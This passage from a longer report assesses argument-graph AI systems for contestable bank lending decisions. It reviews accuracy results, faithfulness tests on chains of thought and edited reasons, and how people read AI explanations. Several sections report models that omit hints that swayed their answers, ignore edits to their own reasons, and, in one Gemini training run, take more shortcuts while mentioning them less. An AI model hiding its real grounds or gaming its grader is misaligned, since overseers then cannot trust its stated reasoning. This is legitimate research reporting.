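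The arguments helped most when the decision model was unsure. When the model was at least 80% confident, the arguments corrected 25 errors and introduced 33. If lending is similar, a bank would gain little accuracy from building graphs for easy applications and more from building them for difficult ones.

The last row of the table is the best evidence for using a formula. The model in that row had the whole graph, including all the scores and the decision model's estimate, yet its accuracy was 3.3 percentage points lower than DF-QuAD's. The trial of intelligence analysts described earlier also supports using a formula, since the analysts had the most trouble with combining the evidence. But Han and colleagues switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning for this task, and a model that reasoned first might have done better.

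### Accuracy with retrieved documents

The evidence on ArgRAG is contradictory. In Zhu and colleagues' own tests, it beat every alternative on both collections of claims and with all three models. With GPT-4.1 mini and ten passages per claim, it judged 90% of health claims correctly, compared with 84% for the model without passages and 67% for the model with the passages in its prompt. The passages seemed to confuse the model, and ArgRAG's graph prevented this.

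Han and colleagues tested ArgRAG on three other collections and found the opposite. The figures below are for ten retrieved passages, and those for five are similar.

| Method | CONFACT | AVeriTeC | DeepFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer without documents | 78.56% | 68.00% | 84.00% |
| Model with the documents in its prompt | 78.23% | 78.00% | 83.00% |
| ArgRAG | 68.69% | 62.31% | 79.50% |
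| ArgRAG with base scores from a model | 69.02% | 65.83% | 80.50% |
| Model with the documents, credibility scores and grounded labels | 80.33% | 77.89% | 82.00% |

One likely reason for the disagreement is that models have become better at handling conflicting documents. On AVeriTeC, the documents raised the newer model's accuracy by ten points, so there was no confusion for ArgRAG to prevent, and it may have discarded useful information. This explanation is only a guess, because the claims and search methods also differed. Both groups had developed their own methods, so neither is a disinterested judge of ArgRAG. The newer results are the better guide for a bank choosing a system today, and they are unfavourable to ArgRAG.

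### ArgEval and the choice of treatment

The brain tumour study by Dejl and colleagues is the closest of these tests to the loan case, because the system had to assess several options for each person. The 360 invented patients covered every combination of five characteristics, such as age and tumour location. The system scored nine treatments for each patient, giving 3,240 scores to compare with labels derived from a cancer specialist's rules.

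They measured the share of scores that matched the labels and how well the system ranked the treatments, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The other methods were a direct score from the model and ArgLLMs-O, the adapted version of ArgLLM. The token counts include everything the model read and wrote.

| Model and method | Scores matching the labels | Ranking | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, direct score | 88% | 0.96 | 24 |
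| gpt-oss-20b, ArgLLMs-O (4 variants) | 84–87% | 0.96–0.97 | 100–119 |
| gpt-oss-20b, ArgEval (8 variants) | 44–85% | 0.85–0.97 | 2–7 |
| Qwen3-30B, direct score | 86% | 0.95 | 23 |
| Qwen3-30B, ArgLLMs-O (4 variants) | 82–86% | 0.97–0.98 | 100–122 |
| Qwen3-30B, ArgEval (8 variants) | 63–88% | 0.90–0.98 | 2–5 |

The best variant of ArgEval matched slightly more labels than any other method and used far fewer tokens than a direct score. But the researchers could identify that variant only after seeing all the results. A bank would have to choose a variant before it had results, and a poor choice could do serious harm. To choose sensibly, the bank would need a set of past cases with decisions known to be good.

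The share of matching scores is also a lenient measure. Scores from 0.5 to 1 match the label "recommended", scores from 0.25 to 0.75 match "maybe recommended", and scores from 0 to 0.5 match "not recommended". If these ranges include their endpoints, a system that gave every treatment exactly 0.5 would match every label without distinguishing between treatments. The ranking is therefore a more meaningful measure, and both argument-based methods could match or beat a direct score on it.

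In all eight comparisons, ArgEval matched fewer labels when a model set the treatment's starting score than when the treatment started at 0.5. The drop ranged from 1 to 32 points. Dejl and colleagues think this is because ArgEval sets the starting score before it has any information about the patient, and a treatment that is good in general may be wrong for a particular person. A bank that reuses its graphs would have the same problem if it gave full loans a high starting score. In this design, the neutral start is better for both accuracy and contestability.

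### What lower accuracy means for contestability

Researchers who develop these methods mostly accept that accuracy isn't the main reason to use them. Freedman and colleagues reply that measures such as accuracy can't capture ArgLLM's most important features, which are that its arguments determine its answer and that a user can change them. Zhu and colleagues also say accuracy alone is not enough when the stakes are high. Dejl and colleagues argue that ArgEval balances performance and cost well, and that corrections can make up for lower performance. When they corrected the shared graphs after examining one patient, the proportion of matching scores rose from 80% to 88%, although they measured this on the same set of patients.

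These are reasonable replies, but the loss of accuracy still matters. If a bank's system had ArgLLM's accuracy in the debate tests, it would get about 343 of every 1,000 decisions wrong, compared with 256 for a direct answer. To match the direct answers' accuracy, challenges would have to reverse about a quarter of the wrong decisions without reversing any right ones. Applicants could also appeal against direct answers, even if they had less information to base an appeal on.

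Applicants won't challenge every kind of error. A firm that the bank wrongly refuses has a reason to object, but a firm offered a loan it can't repay will probably accept it. Someone at the bank would have to catch the second kind of error, and the loan officer may not have time to study the graph.

A large loss of accuracy is a good reason to reject a particular system, even for someone who cares mainly about contestability. The results for Qnt-Arg and the better variants of ArgEval suggest that such a loss is avoidable. A small loss may be worth accepting if people use the graphs to find and correct errors. None of these experiments measured that with real users, and Freedman et al. and Dejl et al. both leave it to future work.

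## Testing whether the arguments drive the recommendation

If the bank computes its recommendation with a fixed rule, it can show the firm how it calculated the score of 0.65 for half the loan. But the statement "we recommend half the loan for these reasons" contains three claims, and the calculation supports only one of them.

| Claim | In the loan case | How it could be false | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
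| The recommendation follows from the graph | These arguments and scores put half the loan first | A model reads the graph and then decides for itself | Change the graph and see whether the recommendation changes as the rule requires |
| The graph states the model's own grounds | The model gave the fall in revenue 0.8 because of the fall | It gave 0.8 partly because of the owner's sex or religion | Change the file and see whether the arguments or scores change |
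| The arguments are true | Revenue fell by 30%, and such a fall makes repayment less likely | The accounts belong to another company | Compare the arguments with the documents and with earlier loans |

The checks described earlier, such as searching the file for each quotation, test whether the arguments are true. Testing whether the arguments determine the recommendation, and whether the model reached its decision for the reasons it lists, requires experiments in which someone changes an input and sees what happens to the output. These two claims are separate from truth, since a graph drawn from the wrong company's accounts can still determine the recommendation perfectly, and a model can list three true reasons for a decision it reached on other grounds.

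### What chains of thought leave out

Researchers have mostly run such experiments on ordinary chains of thought, where a model writes reasoning and then an answer, and no rule connects the two. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts studies that shaped this work, including two from 2023. Turpin and colleagues (2023) put misleading cues into prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an expert. The cues changed the models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and found that the effect on the answer varied widely from task to task.

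In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought 25% of the time and in DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Chains of thought without the hint tended to be longer than those that included it, so length is not evidence that an explanation is complete.

Young repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then again with each kind of hint. The hints, such as a professor's supposed opinion or a leaked answer key, always pointed to a wrong answer. When a hint changed the answer, Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint 39.7% of the time, the lowest rate, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so 89.9% of the time, the highest.

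These percentages depend heavily on who or what does the scoring. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, scored the same 10,276 chains of thought in three ways:

| Scoring method | All cases | Professor's opinion as the hint | DeepSeek-R1, all hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program searches for phrases such as "the professor suggested" | 74.4% | 96.8% | 91.6% |
| The same program, then a panel of three models for cases it missed | 82.6% | 97.3% | 94.8% |
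| Claude Sonnet 4 judges whether the hint served as a reason | 69.7% | 53.9% | 74.8% |

The phrase search counts any mention of the hint, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the model relied on it. A loan assessment that mentioned the applicant's religion only in passing would pass a search for mentions, even if religion had decided the case. The ranking of models also depends on the method. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models with the panel and seventh with Claude Sonnet 4. A bank therefore shouldn't choose a model by comparing faithfulness percentages from different studies.

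Which text the bank can read also matters. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched models' working text and visible answers for words connected with the hint. In 55.4% of the cases where a model followed a hint, the words appeared only in the working text. They appeared in both texts in 32.4% of these cases and in neither in 11.8%. None of the 819 visible answers from GPT-OSS-120B contained them, though 93% of its working texts did. The search was crude, since words like "source" and "pattern" can appear in a long text for other reasons. Even so, a bank that sees only the finished explanation probably misses much of what the working text would show.

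### When the reasoning is more reliable

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs to write out the steps to perform well. It also cites evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A loan decision probably doesn't require written steps. A model can produce "refuse" directly from the file, so the decision need not depend on the written reasons.

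Newer models may also need a chain of thought for fewer tasks. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can complete a much wider range of tasks without one than earlier models could. OpenAI described "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability". Google DeepMind called its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its past models, though it still found the reasoning legible and informative. Davies and Bearman propose five measurements that developers should publish, including a set of faithfulness tests. As of mid-October 2026, none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published all five, and their figures came mostly from private tests that outsiders can't easily repeat.

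The best evidence on the other side comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which appeared in February 2026 and tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases. In a typical pair, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease and explained its answer. A second model then had to predict the first model's answer for a patient who differed in one or two respects, once with the explanation and once without. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

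`gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)`

If predictions were right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, the gain would be 0.1 / 0.3, or a third of the possible improvement. Explanations from all 18 models improved predictions, with gains from 11% to 37%, which suggests that the explanations are informative.

However, most of the gain didn't depend on information specific to the model. When the researchers substituted an explanation from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, the gain was still roughly nine-tenths as large. For the GPT-5 family, it was 31.7% instead of 35.9%. A sensible account of why a patient might have heart disease helps predict any competent model's answers. The remaining difference was consistent across all five families, so the models' own explanations seem to contain some information specific to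 those models, but not much.

The gain is also an average, and it was 42.8% on diabetes cases but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas. All five predictors were wrong for about 6% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model. A bank could reasonably use explanations to learn how a model tends to treat applications, but an applicant who wants to know about one refusal needs stronger evidence.

### Why penalising bad reasons can backfire

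If a bank finds that its model's reasoning mentions religion, Google's experience suggests that training the model to stop mentioning it could hide the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, or earning a good grade without doing the task properly, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

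Cheng (2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty couldn't reach the reasoning, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in the first run. The first run was small and not part of any production model, but Google gives it as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

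The same could happen with argument graphs. If the bank rejected every graph containing an argument about religion and trained the model on the graphs it accepted, the model could learn to leave that argument out and lower the score of an acceptable one instead.

### Editing a model's reasons: "Breaking the Chain"

A challenger does more than read the reasons. The firm changes one and expects the decision to follow. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, tested whether it does, for systems in which a model fills in a checklist or similar structure and then decides. They chose tasks where the structure fully determines the decision, so that every edit has exactly one correct consequence. The procedure had four steps:

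1. The model reads the task, writes the structure and gives a decision.
2. The researchers compare the structure with the correct one. If the model got it right, they introduce an error. If the model got it wrong, they replace it with the correct version.
3. They give the model the original task again, with the edited structure in place as though the model had written it, and the model writes only the decision.
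4. A program works out which decision the edited structure implies and compares it with the model's.

In one example, a model graded a student's chemistry answer against a checklist of eight items. It marked seven as true and gave a grade of 7. When the researchers changed one of those to false, the model lowered the grade to 6. For another student, the model had marked four items as true, two of them wrongly, and had given a grade of 6. When given the correct checklist, with two true items, it lowered the grade to 2. Both changes are what a teacher correcting the checklist would want.

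This was much less dependable across 12 models and four datasets. The researchers measured how often a model's decision matched its own structure, then how often it matched both before and after the edit. The difference between the two rates shows how much of the apparent faithfulness disappears when someone changes the reasons.

| Dataset and task | Structure | Matched before the edit | Matched before and after | Gap (points) |
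|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem: grade a chemistry answer | 6–8 true-or-false items | 63% | 46% | 18 |
| AVeriTeC: check a claim | Yes-or-no answers to 1–7 questions | 70% | 46% | 24 |
| TabFact: check a statement against a table | A query to run on the table | 29% | 22% | 7 |
| CRUXEval: predict what a short program returns | The value of each variable, line by line | 46% | 23% | 24 |

(These are averages over all 12 models, with gaps calculated before rounding. Somov and colleagues give the gap on the three datasets other than TabFact as around 18 to 23 points.)

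On TabFact, models' decisions matched their own queries less than a third of the time to begin with. There was little apparent faithfulness to lose, so the small gap there is not a good result.

Larger models did better at grading, where there is no obvious way to reach the grade without adding up the checklist. The three largest had gaps of 6 to 13 points. On the programming task, larger models often did worse. The largest, Qwen3-235B, gave an answer that matched its own account of the program 74% of the time, but it matched both before and after the edit only 16% of the time. Suppose a program adds 1 to a number and doubles the result. For an input of 3, the intermediate value is 4 and the answer is 8. If someone changes the 4 to a 7, the answer should become 14, but a capable model can look at the program again and still write 8. Somov and colleagues think this is what happened, because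 a model that is better at solving a problem directly relies less on the reasons it has written down.

One could defend the model that writes 8, since the edit was false and the answer is right. But in most comparisons, models followed an introduced error more often than a correction. That is harder to defend, and it is a problem for contestability because a firm with a valid challenge is offering a correction. Task difficulty may explain part of the difference, because the researchers could only correct structures that the model had got wrong, and those probably came from harder tasks.

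### Letting a program compute the answer

A gap can also come from arithmetic errors. A model that uses the checklist may still add it up wrongly, and a test that requires two correct sums will catch more of these errors than a test that requires one. To separate bad arithmetic from ignored reasons, Somov and colleagues had eight of the models pass their structure to an external program that computed the decision, so the models only had to copy the structure correctly.

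This closed most of the gap, leaving less than 3 points in most combinations of model and dataset. On the fact-checking task, no model's gap exceeded 3 points, though one had started at 63 in this comparison. The main results give that model a starting gap of 41, so the size of its improvement is less certain than its final gap. The larger gaps that remained were in small models that struggled to copy the structure. Gemma 2 2B still had a gap of 26 points on the grading task, and Falcon 3 3B had one of 18.

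Two other remedies were less effective. The researchers tried telling the models that someone might have edited the structure and that it took priority over everything else, including common sense. For Qwen3 8B, the strongest wording raised the share of decisions that matched before and after the edit from 52% to 63% on grading, but lowered it from 31% to 21% on fact-checking. They also trained two models on pairs of responses, one that followed the edit and one that ignored it. This training raised Qwen3 8B's share of matching decisions on grading to 73%. On fact-checking, its accuracy rose from 63% to 92%, but it followed edits no more often than before, so measuring accuracy alone would have made the training look completely successful.

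The external program had a cost of its own:

| Average accuracy | No structure | Structure, model decides | Structure, program decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 27% | 28% | 29% |
| AVeriTeC | 82% | 59% | 50% |
| TabFact | 41% | 49% | 28% |
| CRUXEval | Not reported | 40% | 30% |

(The first column leaves out the largest model.)

Having a program compute the verdict doesn't correct mistakes in the checklist. A model that decides for itself can fill in the checklist wrongly and still reach the right verdict by judging the claim directly. A program uses only the checklist, so every mistake in it affects the answer. ArgLLM lost accuracy in a similar way when its claims started from a neutral 0.5 instead of the model's own estimate. An answer can also be consistent with its checklist and still be wrong. In the grading results, models' grades matched their own checklists 63% of the time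 but were correct only 28% of the time.

All 12 models were open-weight, and most were small. Half were Qwen3 models, whose built-in reasoning mode the researchers switched off to keep the comparison fair. A current model that reasoned first might use a correction properly, but it might also be better at solving the task directly and ignore the correction, as the larger models did with the programs. The tests also used tasks where a checklist fully determines the answer, which is not true of lending. For a bank, the most useful finding is the contrast between the two designs, which suggests that the bank should not have a model make the decision from the finished graph.

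### What "faithful by construction" covers

ArgLLM, ArgRAG and ArgEval already follow that advice, because a program computes the final strengths with a fixed rule. Dejl and colleagues therefore describe the graphs as explanations that are "faithful by construction" and contrast them with chains of thought.

They are right about the step from the graph to the recommendation, because no model can reread the file at that point and return to its first answer. The same repair worked in *Breaking the Chain*, and it is an advantage over a written explanation.

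The guarantee does not cover how a model wrote the arguments or, in ArgLLM and ArgEval, how it set the base scores. A model generates a score such as "0.8" the same way it generates a decision such as "refuse", so anything that can sway the decision can also sway the score.

Suppose the bank runs the firm's file twice, changing only the owner's sex. The model writes the same arguments both times, but its scores for the full loan differ:

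| | First file | Second file |
|---|---|---|
| On-time payments | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Signed orders | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Fall in revenue | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Full loan, final strength | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Half the loan, final strength | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Recommendation | Half the loan | Full loan |

Each graph is a faithful account of its own calculation, and neither contains an argument about sex.

How far this can happen depends on when the model sets the scores. ArgLLM scores arguments afresh for each claim, so if the bank puts the whole file in the scoring prompt, anything in the file can influence the scores. ArgEval scores its arguments from the guidelines before anyone applies, so an applicant's sex can't affect those scores. It could still affect how a model reads the case description and fills in the values that decide which arguments apply. The written policy could also be unfair, but an auditor can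 read it. This is a considerable advantage of reusable graphs that their accuracy figures don't measure.

### Testing the graph

The bank can start by deleting arguments from the graph without changing the file or the scores. If a program computes the recommendation, these deletions show which arguments it depends on and can reveal a software fault, but they can't reveal a hidden motive. The table uses the original scores for the loan case and the DF-QuAD rule.

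| Edit | Full loan | Half the loan | Refusal | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.55 | Half the loan |
| Delete the on-time payments | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.70 | Refusal |
| Delete the signed orders | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.65 | Tie |
| Delete the fall in revenue | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.15 | Full loan |
| Delete the guarantor's promise | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.55 | Refusal |
| Reverse the fall in revenue, so that it favours lending | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.03 | Full loan |
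| Lower the fall in revenue from 0.8 to 0.5 for the full loan and refusal | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.40 | Half the loan |

All the changes go in the expected direction, so the program appears to work. The second row is odd, though, because without the payment record the bank would refuse the firm outright, even with a guarantor. This happens because, as noted earlier, the graph for half the loan omits the payments and the orders, so deleting the payments strengthens refusal without changing the score for half the loan. If that graph included both arguments, half the loan would score 0.73 after the deletion, still above refusal at 0.70. The omission would therefore change the recommendation if someone successfully challenged the payment record.

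If a model makes the final decision from the graph, as in one variant Han and colleagues tried, the same edits become a real test of the model. The bank should then include corrections as well as introduced errors, since models may handle them differently.

### Testing the model that wrote the graph

The next set of tests changes the firm's file and runs the whole system again, so that the model writes and scores new arguments.

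The bank makes pairs of files that differ only in one fact that should make no difference, such as the owner's sex or religion, and compares the arguments, scores and recommendations. If the scores differ systematically and no argument explains the difference, some of the model's grounds are missing from the graph.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* gives an example of what this kind of test can catch. GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight, killing four men, or swerve, killing four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. The stated principle was reasonable, and the first answer alone gave readers no reason to suspect that the choice depended on the victims' sex.

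A single pair could differ by chance, so the bank should also run some unchanged files several times to measure how much the scores vary. If scores typically vary by about 0.1 between runs, the average difference over 100 independent pairs would be uncertain by only about 0.014, and a consistent shift of 0.05 would stand out. Comparing recommendations is much less sensitive. The lending test described at the start needed 2,500 applications to establish a difference of 3.7 percentage points in approvals. The graph is therefore useful as a source of scores to compare even where it is not faithful, provided that the bank also checks whether the model wrote different arguments for the two files.

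**One test is to change a fact that the graph treats as important.** If the fall in revenue has a score of 0.8, the bank can change the fall from 30% to 3% and see whether the score drops. A score that stays at 0.8 suggests that it depends on the words "revenue fell" and not on the size of the fall. *Position* (2026) describes a similar test for chains of thought, which alters the factors described as decisive in the reasoning and checks whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly.

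Testing how a model uses ordinary facts is as important as testing how it uses protected ones. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* studied income predictions and found that misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation was changed, but not when sex, race or age was. A bank that tested only for discrimination could fail to notice that a model explained poorly how it used the accounts.

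The bank can remove a fact from the file, such as the signed orders, and have the model write a new graph. The argument about orders should disappear, and the other scores should stay roughly the same. If the payment record's score rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and offsets the loss, the model may be setting scores to fit a recommendation it has already reached. The bank can investigate further by asking the model for a recommendation without a graph, then checking whether the scores change to keep the graph in line with that recommendation.

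One model can write the arguments from the full file, and a second can score them without seeing irrelevant facts such as the owner's name, sex or religion. If the scores change when the second model is given those facts, the facts are affecting the scores. Hiding them permanently is also a sensible precaution, but the wording of an argument or the type of business may reveal the same information.

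Passing these tests doesn't prove that the graph includes everything that influenced the model. The bank can test only the facts it thinks of, using only the model's inputs and outputs. Researchers with access to a model's internals can also remove knowledge from the model and see whether the answer changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* finds that faithfulness to the model's internal knowledge and faithfulness to its input text are "related but asymmetric", so testing one is a poor substitute for testing the other.

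The results also apply only to the model and prompts that were tested. If the supplier replaces the model, the same arguments may get different scores for different reasons, so the bank has to run the tests again.

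## Presenting the arguments to the person who decides

Even when a program computes the right recommendation from a well-checked graph, the loan officer can approve it without reading any of the arguments. The officer's response depends partly on whether the screen shows a recommendation or only the evidence, one side of the case or both, and paragraphs or a diagram. Researchers have tested all of these choices, mostly on paid participants solving puzzles or judging claims.

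### Whether people read the reasons

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked people to predict which university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw an AI system's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then made a final choice. In one case, the researchers hid an instruction in the explanation telling participants to pick the wrong answer, and 87% of those who saw the case missed it. Across the whole study, the 283 participants analysed spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases.

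The researchers concede that they hid the instruction too well. They had also put it in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so participants had little reason to read on. But a real loan officer is also least likely to read the arguments when the AI agrees with their first choice. Participants spent about 46% less time on their final choice when the AI agreed with them. An officer who already leans towards half the loan may skim the arguments for it and not notice that the revenue figure belongs to another company.

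Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, had 27 people solve visual puzzles in three stages. They got 37.0% right working alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after seeing its explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer but rose when they saw the explanation.

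In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. They didn't help people spot wrong advice, which people overrode 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be chance.

### Evidence without a recommendation

One response is for the AI to help people decide without recommending an answer. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, describes two imaginary friends who help with hard decisions. Bluster always gives an answer and defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, gives you the evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you raise, but never offers an answer. When Miller described the two at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. Most explainable AI resembles Bluster, and Miller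 proposes a kind called evaluative AI that resembles Prudence.

In Miller's example, a doctor examines a skin lesion that could have any of seven diagnoses. The system highlights the three most likely without ranking them. The doctor selects one of these, basal cell carcinoma, and the screen lists the lesion's colour, scarring, occasional bleeding and position on the back as evidence for it. The screen lists the lesion's asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against it. The doctor can then examine the other diagnoses in the same way before deciding.

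This goes further than cognitive forcing, which makes people wait for the recommendation or commit to an answer first. Cognitive forcing reduces over-reliance somewhat, but the explanation still covers only the machine's preferred answer. Miller also cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on one diagnosis did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every diagnosis did little better. The best trainees jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. This gives the bank a reason to put the objections to the officer's favoured option where the officer will see them, and not just list everything.

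Miller recommends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes. He concedes that people who ignore recommendations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing the evidence will probably take more mental effort.

If the bank computes its recommendation from a graph, an evaluative screen would have to leave out the final strengths, because showing 0.65 beside 0.55 amounts to a recommendation. It would list only the payments, the orders, the fall in revenue and the guarantor's promise under each option. The officer would then have to weigh these arguments, the step that the intelligence analysts described earlier had the most trouble with. The bank would also lose the guarantee that the stated arguments determine the decision. As a compromise, the bank could show the arguments first and reveal the computed strengths only after the officer has recorded a view.

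#### The house-price trial

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested evaluative AI on 302 people, who judged whether each of 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. The system measured how strongly each feature of a house counted for or against each price, using a quantity called the weight of evidence:

`weight = log [P(feature if the hypothesis is true) / P(feature if it is false)]`

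Suppose 40% of firms that defaulted had first suffered a large fall in revenue, compared with 10% of firms that repaid. The weight of such a fall is log 4, or about 1.4, in favour of default. A feature equally common in both groups has a weight of 0.

One group of participants saw the system's predicted price and the evidence about it. A second group saw the same evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, also without a prediction. The system was wrong about half the houses.

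| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence about the hidden prediction only | Evidence about all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the system when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Minutes taken | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The evidence about all three prices made people more sceptical, and it also helped them tell right predictions from wrong ones. People who saw the prediction agreed with it 82% of the time when it was right and 74% when it was wrong, so they could barely tell the difference. People who saw evidence about all three prices agreed 76% of the time when the prediction was right and 53% when it was wrong. For people who saw evidence about one unnamed price, the gap was less than five points, probably because they couldn't tell which price the evidence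 was about.

But evidence can mislead people as much as a recommendation can. For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price and strong evidence counted against a high one. In a follow-up study where people explained their choices, every participant who saw this evidence chose medium, but the house had sold for a high price. Hiding the recommendation won't protect the firm if a model gives the fall in revenue too high a score.

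#### The five-condition trial

A later trial found no such gain in accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, analysed 290 people, who looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. The sets contained misleading clues, and the AI was right 70% of the time. The researchers separated two things that an accuracy figure mixes together: how well people tell a real theme from a false one, and how much evidence they require before saying yes. They used two measures from signal detection theory:

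`sensitivity: d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false alarm rate)`

`criterion: c = −0.5 × [Z(hit rate) + Z(false alarm rate)]`

`Z` turns a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. A higher `d′` means better discrimination. A lower `c` means the person needs less evidence to say yes.

Take two invented loan officers, and count approving a sound firm as a hit and approving an unsound one as a false alarm.

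| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound firms approved | 80% | 90% |
| Unsound firms approved | 20% | 34% |
| Sensitivity (`d′`) | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Criterion (`c`) | 0 | −0.43 |
| Right decisions, if half the firms are sound | 80% | 78% |

Their accuracy is almost the same, but Officer B makes far more bad loans and turns away fewer good firms, a difference that a bank would hardly notice if it tracked only accuracy.

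Benk and Miller found no significant differences between their five groups in accuracy or sensitivity. The criterion did differ:

| What people saw | Change in criterion compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| A recommendation | −0.19 |
| A recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 |
| A recommendation with tools for exploring alternatives | −0.21 |
| The same kind of tools without a recommendation | −0.09 (could be chance) |

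They call this shift a hidden bias. For Officer A, a shift of −0.2 would raise approvals of unsound firms from 20% to 26%, and of sound firms from 80% to 85%. The shift was largest with the explanation, which counts against the expectation that explanations make people more careful.

The result is weaker than its name suggests. The baseline in the researchers' model was 1.16, so people leaned heavily towards saying no. The recommendations moved them towards the neutral point, and whether that is a bias or a correction depends on which error is worse. The group without a recommendation may also have shifted, since the reported uncertainty means its true change could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.21 to 0.03. That range includes the change of −0.19 for a plain recommendation.

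Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are just as susceptible as novices, because participants who knew more about the task discriminated better but did not differ measurably in their criterion. However, the participants were all members of the public who did not make such judgments for a living. They took 48.5 seconds per decision when they explored the evidence without a recommendation, compared with 28.9 seconds when they received a plain recommendation.

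Both trials support withholding the recommendation if the bank's main worry is that officers will copy it, but only the house-price trial suggests that withholding it will also improve their decisions.

### Showing one side or both

If the bank does show a recommendation, it can show only the reasons for it or the objections as well. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared these two approaches in a study of 80 crowdworkers, who each judged 20 claims as true or false. Other people had based the claims on Wikipedia and written them to fool readers. One group saw an explanation from GPT-3.5 that gave a verdict with reasons. For another group, the researchers prompted the model to argue separately that the claim was true and that it was false, and showed the two explanations side by side. The other groups saw ten Wikipedia passages,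 the passages with the one-sided explanation, or only the claim.

| What people saw | Right answers when the one-sided explanation was right | Right answers when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% |

People did worse with a wrong one-sided explanation than with no help. Showing both sides fixed this but lowered accuracy by 14 points when the one-sided explanation was right. At these rates, showing both sides gives more right answers overall only if the model is wrong more than 40% of the time. GPT-3.5 was wrong 22% of the time, so one-sided explanations were better for overall accuracy, though not for catching errors. Today's models are wrong less often on such claims, so showing both sides would lower overall accuracy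 even more.

Explaining both sides also did not clearly beat showing people the passages, which are the closest thing in this study to the firm's own accounts. But people took 2.5 minutes per claim with the passages, compared with one minute with the one-sided explanation.

In 41.8% of comments, people said they chose the more convincing side. This fails when the model argues convincingly for a false claim. For example, one claim ranked the baseball manager Joe Torre third in all-time wins, when he was fifth, and the supporting explanation simply asserted that he was third. In another 26.9% of comments, people noticed that both explanations pointed to the same answer. GPT-3.5 sometimes failed to argue for the wrong side even when prompted to, which revealed the answer. A stronger model would probably leave fewer such clues. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) expects that presenting a case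 for and against will reduce over-reliance but not eliminate it. The GPT-3.5 explanations could not rebut each other, unlike the arguments in the debate experiments covered later.

One-sided explanations can also help people. Cohen and colleagues gave people ten logic questions from the US law school admission test, with answers from a newer model, ChatGPT-5. They chose the questions so that four of the answers were wrong. People who saw only the answers got 48.5% of the questions right, and people who also saw the model's explanations got 72.5% right. With explanations, people followed correct answers more often and corrected wrong ones 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% without them.

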